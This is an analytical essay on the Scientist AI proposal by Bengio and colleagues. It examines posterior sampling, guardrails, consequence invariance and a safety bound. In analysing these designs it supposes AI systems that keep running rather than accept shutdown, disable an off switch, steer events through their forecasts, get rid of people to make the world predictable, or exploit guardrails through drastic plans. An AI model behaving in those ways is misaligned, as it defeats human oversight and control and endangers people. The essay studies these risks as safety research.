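The sampler hardly optimizes when optimization is measured in bits. Shutdown is the best of 101 outcomes, so choosing it counts as 6.7 bits of optimization, but the sampler chooses it so rarely that it averages only 0.6 bits. Weak steering toward a goal does not guarantee that a system will allow a shutdown, because the base distribution may already favor other outcomes.

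Lowering the temperature helps in this case. The sampler is equally likely to stop or continue at $\lambda=1/2$, and continues only 9% of the time at $\lambda=1/3$. But colder sampling also gives more weight to scoring errors, so it trades one kind of safety for another, whereas changing the base does not.

A uniform base over outcomes is also hard to define, because the number of outcomes depends on how finely the designer distinguishes them. The sampler continues 99% of the time if each way of continuing is split into ten versions that differ only in details the reward ignores, but only 9% of the time if the designer treats continuing as a single outcome.

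An entropy bonus on individual actions can have the same effect without anyone listing outcomes. Suppose stopping now gives a reward of 10, while continuing leads to four more choices between two actions, followed by a reward of 1 regardless of which actions are chosen. The four choices allow 16 paths. At $\lambda=1$, a maximum-entropy policy continues with probability 16/26, or 62%, because stopping would give up the entropy of the remaining choices.

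None of this shows that a sampler would resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't support the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money, for example, would help most people with their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things.

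The shutdown example separates the first two claims in the opposite direction. The sampler usually continues, even though continuing doesn't help it reach its highest-reward outcome. The harm depends on what the 100 outcomes are. If one of them involves disabling the off switch, the sampler with a uniform base picks it 0.9% of the time. If that outcome's reward were 1,000 instead of 1, the sampler would pick it 90% of the time, and a maximizer would pick it every time.

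## Does the equivalence undermine posterior sampling in Scientist AI?

The equivalence undermines the idea that sampling keeps a system from having goals, since the same formula can sample plans for reaching a goal. Scientist AI's freedom from goals therefore has to come mostly from what the reward measures, which is the focus of its developers' 2026 papers. The equivalence leaves one benefit of posterior sampling intact, which is that a system that averages over theories won't ignore a plausible warning of harm.

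### How the design uses proportional sampling

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal divides Scientist AI into two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data $D$, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The world model should draw each theory $\theta$ with its posterior probability $P(\theta|D)$, which is proportional to prior times likelihood. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its prior probability, so a theory ten bits longer than another must make the data 1,024 times as probable to have the same posterior probability.

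To find the probability of an event $y$, the inference machine averages the theories' predictions:

$$P(y|D)=\sum_\theta P(\theta|D)\,P(y|\theta,D).$$

There are far too many theories to list, so both parts would be neural networks that approximate these probabilities. Bengio explains in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference* that a GFlowNet whose reward is prior times likelihood learns to sample from the posterior. It also learns sums over parts of that distribution, which are needed to compute the averages.

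Bengio and colleagues themselves connect Bayesian inference to regularized optimization. They compare maximum likelihood to reward maximization, and Bayesian inference to "reward matching" done "with maximum entropy regularization". The comparison is apt because Bayes' rule gives the optimum of a regularized objective, though the exact regularizer is a KL penalty relative to the prior instead of plain entropy.

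### What averaging over theories adds

Suppose two theories fit the data. The first has posterior probability 0.55 and gives a proposed action a 0.01 chance of causing harm. The second has posterior probability 0.45 and gives the action a 0.9 chance of causing harm. The posterior-weighted average chance of harm is 0.55 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41, while a system that uses only the more probable theory estimates 0.01. A guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 0.05 would block this action if it used the average, but approve it if it used only the more probable theory.

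The benefit comes from the weights in the average, not from randomness. With two theories, a computer can calculate the average exactly. If it instead drew one theory at random and relied on it, it would approve the action 55% of the time. If it averaged ten random draws, it would approve the action only when all ten missed the second theory, which would happen 0.25% of the time. Random draws are useful when there are too many theories to calculate the average exactly.

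Bengio earlier proposed a different test, which rejects an action if, for any single theory, the probability that the theory is true and the action causes harm exceeds a threshold. Here that probability is 0.405 for the second theory, so the action fails this test too. But the test can miss a danger spread over many theories. If 100 equally probable theories each imply a 50% chance of harm, the probability for each is only 0.005, and the action passes with a threshold of 0.01.

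The caution also depends on temperature. At $\lambda=1/10$, the weights of the two theories become 88% and 12%, and the estimated harm falls from 41% to 12%. At $\lambda=1/50$, the estimate is 1%, the same as for the likelier theory alone. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues note that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer. That may help in a search for good explanations, but a guardrail that sampled theories at such low temperatures would lose the protection the posterior offers.

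### The same formula with a different reward

The formula, base times reward, also applies to plans. If we replace the theory with a plan and the likelihood with the plan's chance of achieving some goal, the sampler draws plans that are likely to achieve that goal. The identity and the GFlowNet losses stay the same.

| | Reward measures fit to fixed data | Reward measures a preferred future |
|---|---|---|
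| Draw in proportion to reward | Many theories, including plausible warnings | Many plans for reaching the goal |
| Take the highest reward | One theory, often held too confidently | One plan for reaching the goal |

Sampling instead of maximizing guards against overconfidence. Whether the system steers toward a goal depends on the column.

The 2025 proposal includes samplers of both kinds. Besides a theory sampler, Bengio and colleagues would train a GFlowNet to suggest experiments, favoring more informative ones. An experiment's information gain is how much its result would reduce uncertainty about the theories on average. In the two-theory example, carrying out the dangerous action to see whether it does harm would remove 73% of the uncertainty on average. A sampler that drew experiments in proportion to information gain would therefore suggest it more than twice as often as a harmless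 experiment that removes 30%. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues would put a guardrail on the experiment generator, although it samples by the same rule as the theory generator.

Even a reward for accuracy can make a system prefer some futures over others. Suppose customers believe a system's forecasts about their bank. If it predicts failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it predicts survival, the bank survives 80% of the time. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts therefore does better by predicting failure. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that an AI trained this way might try to make the world easier to predict, even by getting rid of people. Scientist AI's training would instead reward good explanations of past data.

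Fitting past data isn't sufficient either, because much of that data is text by people who were pursuing goals, and a network that learns to predict raw text learns to imitate them. The developers therefore want to label nearly all text as a record that somebody made a claim, and to reserve a separate "factual" form for measurements, proofs and hypotheses. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with statements that the Earth is flat. With the labels, the system would learn more about the people who make these statements, but wouldn't necessarily assign a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

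### Consequence invariance

In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues turn these ideas into requirements for training a network they call the Predictor. The training objective must be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior and positive otherwise. This requirement helps rule out goals only because the target is a posterior over facts. The KL divergence from any target distribution is also zero at a match and positive otherwise, even if the target is a distribution over plans for taking over a company.

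A second requirement, consequence invariance, forbids training that rewards, penalizes or selects a Predictor for the effects its answers would have. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning on real outcomes, as well as less obvious forms of selection, such as deploying ten versions and keeping the one with the best record. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Training can correct these forecasts if they are wrong, but not because the predicted effects are unwelcome.

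The formal definition uses relabelings of the future. A relabeling $\sigma$ exchanges possible futures that the prior $P_0$ treats alike and leaves the past unchanged. A Predictor $Q$ is consequence-invariant if $Q(y|x)=Q(\sigma y|\sigma x)$ for every such relabeling, where $x$ is the context of a question and $y$ is the event in question. The posterior passes because $\sigma$ preserves both the prior and the past data:

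$$P(\sigma y|\sigma x,D)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y,\sigma x,D)}{P_0(\sigma x,D)}=\frac{P_0(y,x,D)}{P_0(x,D)}=P(y|x,D).$$

For example, suppose a future coin flip will decide between two outcomes, and nothing in the past favors either. The posterior gives each 50%, and swapping their names changes nothing. If someone who prefers the first outcome multiplies these probabilities by rewards of 9 and 1, they become 90% and 10% after normalizing, and swapping the names reverses them. Both distributions are proportional to a base times a reward, but only the posterior is consequence-invariant.

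Bengio and colleagues also work through a case in which forecasts have effects. A number moves up or down one step at a time, and within limits, the forecast chance of a step up becomes the true chance. The Predictor could therefore steer the number with its forecasts. Exchanging up and down is a valid relabeling, so an invariant Predictor that pulls toward +5 in one position must pull equally hard toward −5 in the mirror-image position. This prevents it from steering the number toward +5 from every position, but it could still steer the number toward zero, because the exchange leaves zero unchanged. The protection is limited by the available symmetries, and it doesn't cover outcomes that the past already determines.

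An untrained network will not satisfy the condition, so the safety case applies the condition to the training process instead. Bengio and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to check from a system's behavior, and they have not fully worked out how the formal symmetry relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

### What is left for sampling to do

The safety case does not require a GFlowNet or drawing theories at random. Competing explanations are still weighted in proportion to prior times likelihood, because the posterior is the target, but the Predictor outputs a probability rather than a randomly chosen theory.

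Random draws remain useful for hard questions. A second network, the Explainer, generates statements that bear on the question, such as the steps of a possible proof. The system draws true or false for each statement according to the Predictor's probabilities, answers the question assuming those values, and averages the answers over many draws. The choice of statements affects this average only because the Predictor's probabilities are not perfectly consistent.

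Fornasiere and colleagues say this creative component can even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the component that assigns probabilities evaluates them neutrally. The developers therefore don't rely on the creative component or on randomness to keep the system neutral.

### The safety bound

The main theorem of the safety case bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers.

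The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network starts from random settings, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. No band then contains a share above $CR$, and neither does their weighted average, so at every stage of training

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le CR.$$

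If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The theorem assumes that some finite $C$ exists, and the bound is useful only if $CR$ is small. Consequence invariance supports the assumption that $C$ is small, since nothing in training then directly favors dangerous Predictors, but doesn't prove it. The wider safety case also assumes that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer events, and that the exact posterior with its guardrail would be safe over a whole deployment. The last assumption could fail because the risks from many individually acceptable answers can add up to a large one.

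The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 people, which requires the guardrail to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They give this figure only to illustrate scale, and it would be far too optimistic if the errors had a common cause. If one Predictor in a million had a single flaw that produced all 10,000 errors, $R$ would be at least about one in a million. Errors were linked in this way in the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen, where rewarding a wrong answer to one problem made the same answer more likely on others.

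### A truthful system can still supply plans

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, objected that a predictor is too easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask how likely each action is to achieve a goal and then carry out the best one. Bengio and colleagues concede part of this point in the 2025 proposal, writing that sampling high-probability plans "might mimic reward maximization" even without a formal reward.

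To see how the formula leads to this, suppose someone asks which plan an agent followed, given that it achieved its goal. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each plan is proportional to how often agents try it times how often it works. Suppose agents use ordinary methods 999 times in 1,000, and these succeed once in 1,000 attempts. The rest of the time, agents use a drastic method that always works. A truthful answer then gives the drastic method a probability of about 50%. If ordinary methods succeed only once in a million attempts, that rises to 99.9%. So a truthful answer more closely resembles a maximizer's choice as the goal gets harder.

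One of the safeguards in the 2025 proposal limits this effect. Bengio and colleagues suggest rejecting questions whose premise is very improbable, because conditional probabilities become unreliable there and a system might exploit loopholes. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{plan}|\text{success})\le\frac{P(\text{plan})}{P(\text{success})}.$$

If the system rejects every question whose premise has a probability below 1%, no answer can multiply a plan's probability by more than 100. This rule gives the same guarantee as a 1% quantilizer and has the same drawback, since the system would refuse to help with any goal that agents rarely achieve. In the example, it would reject both versions of the question.

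A guardrail on the plans themselves helps less when safe solutions are rare. Suppose one candidate plan in a million achieves the goal safely, while one in ten million achieves it harmfully and still passes the guardrail. About 9% of the successful plans that the guardrail approves would be harmful. If safe solutions were 100 times rarer, about 91% would be harmful.

The developers have given two further replies. Fornasiere and colleagues would bar public users from asking how agents would behave, which blocks the question about successful plans. This restriction can't be the whole answer, because Bengio tells 80,000 Hours that the long-term aim is to build an agent out of such a predictor. For that agent, he proposes training the part that chooses actions together with the guardrail, in a single network, so that it doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail where the guardrail is uncertain.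 He expects the agent to have guarantees similar to the Predictor's, but the 2026 safety case covers only the Predictor and leaves agents built on it to later work.

### When the network misses a theory

The other main criticism is that nobody can compute the exact posterior. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 5% predicts a 90% chance of harm, and all the others predict 1%. The correct average is 5.5%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks the action. If a network leaves out the 5% theory, it estimates 1%, and the guardrail allows the action. This omission lowers the regularized objective by only 0.05.

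Bengio worries less about other kinds of error, because slightly wrong weights are easier to measure and correct, and false theories that the network wrongly rates as plausible should mostly make it too cautious. The second point depends on the decision rule. If the system rejects an action whenever any plausible theory predicts harm, an extra theory can only add rejections. If the system averages the predictions instead, a false theory that predicts no harm lowers the estimated risk. In the first example, giving such a theory half the total weight would cut the estimate from 41% to about 21%.

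One remedy is to explore theories that the network currently considers unlikely. GFlowNets suit this because, as Bengio points out, their losses can use samples from any source without reweighting. Another remedy is to give the network every published theory as a candidate, so that it at least considers the warnings people could derive from them. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding all the world's mountains with just an altimeter, and accept that only visiting every point could guarantee success.

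Their general reply is that more computation brings the network closer to the posterior, and that until then it should decline to answer when it is unsure. Declining works only if the network recognizes its uncertainty, which is least likely for a theory it has never considered. The safety bound doesn't address this problem, because it concerns coordinated errors. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case by Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, says that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, but that the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes.

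Even a complete set of theories would help only if the system reported their implications truthfully. The two-theory example assumed that the system would express the second theory's warning as a 0.9 chance of harm. A network trained largely on human statements might instead report what a person would say about the action. Getting a model to report what it has learned about the world is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues reply that the factual form lets users ask about the world directly, and that training requires the system to estimate whether each claim is true whenever it explains why somebody made it. They acknowledge that this is a partial solution, because the network may hold information that it can't express in language.
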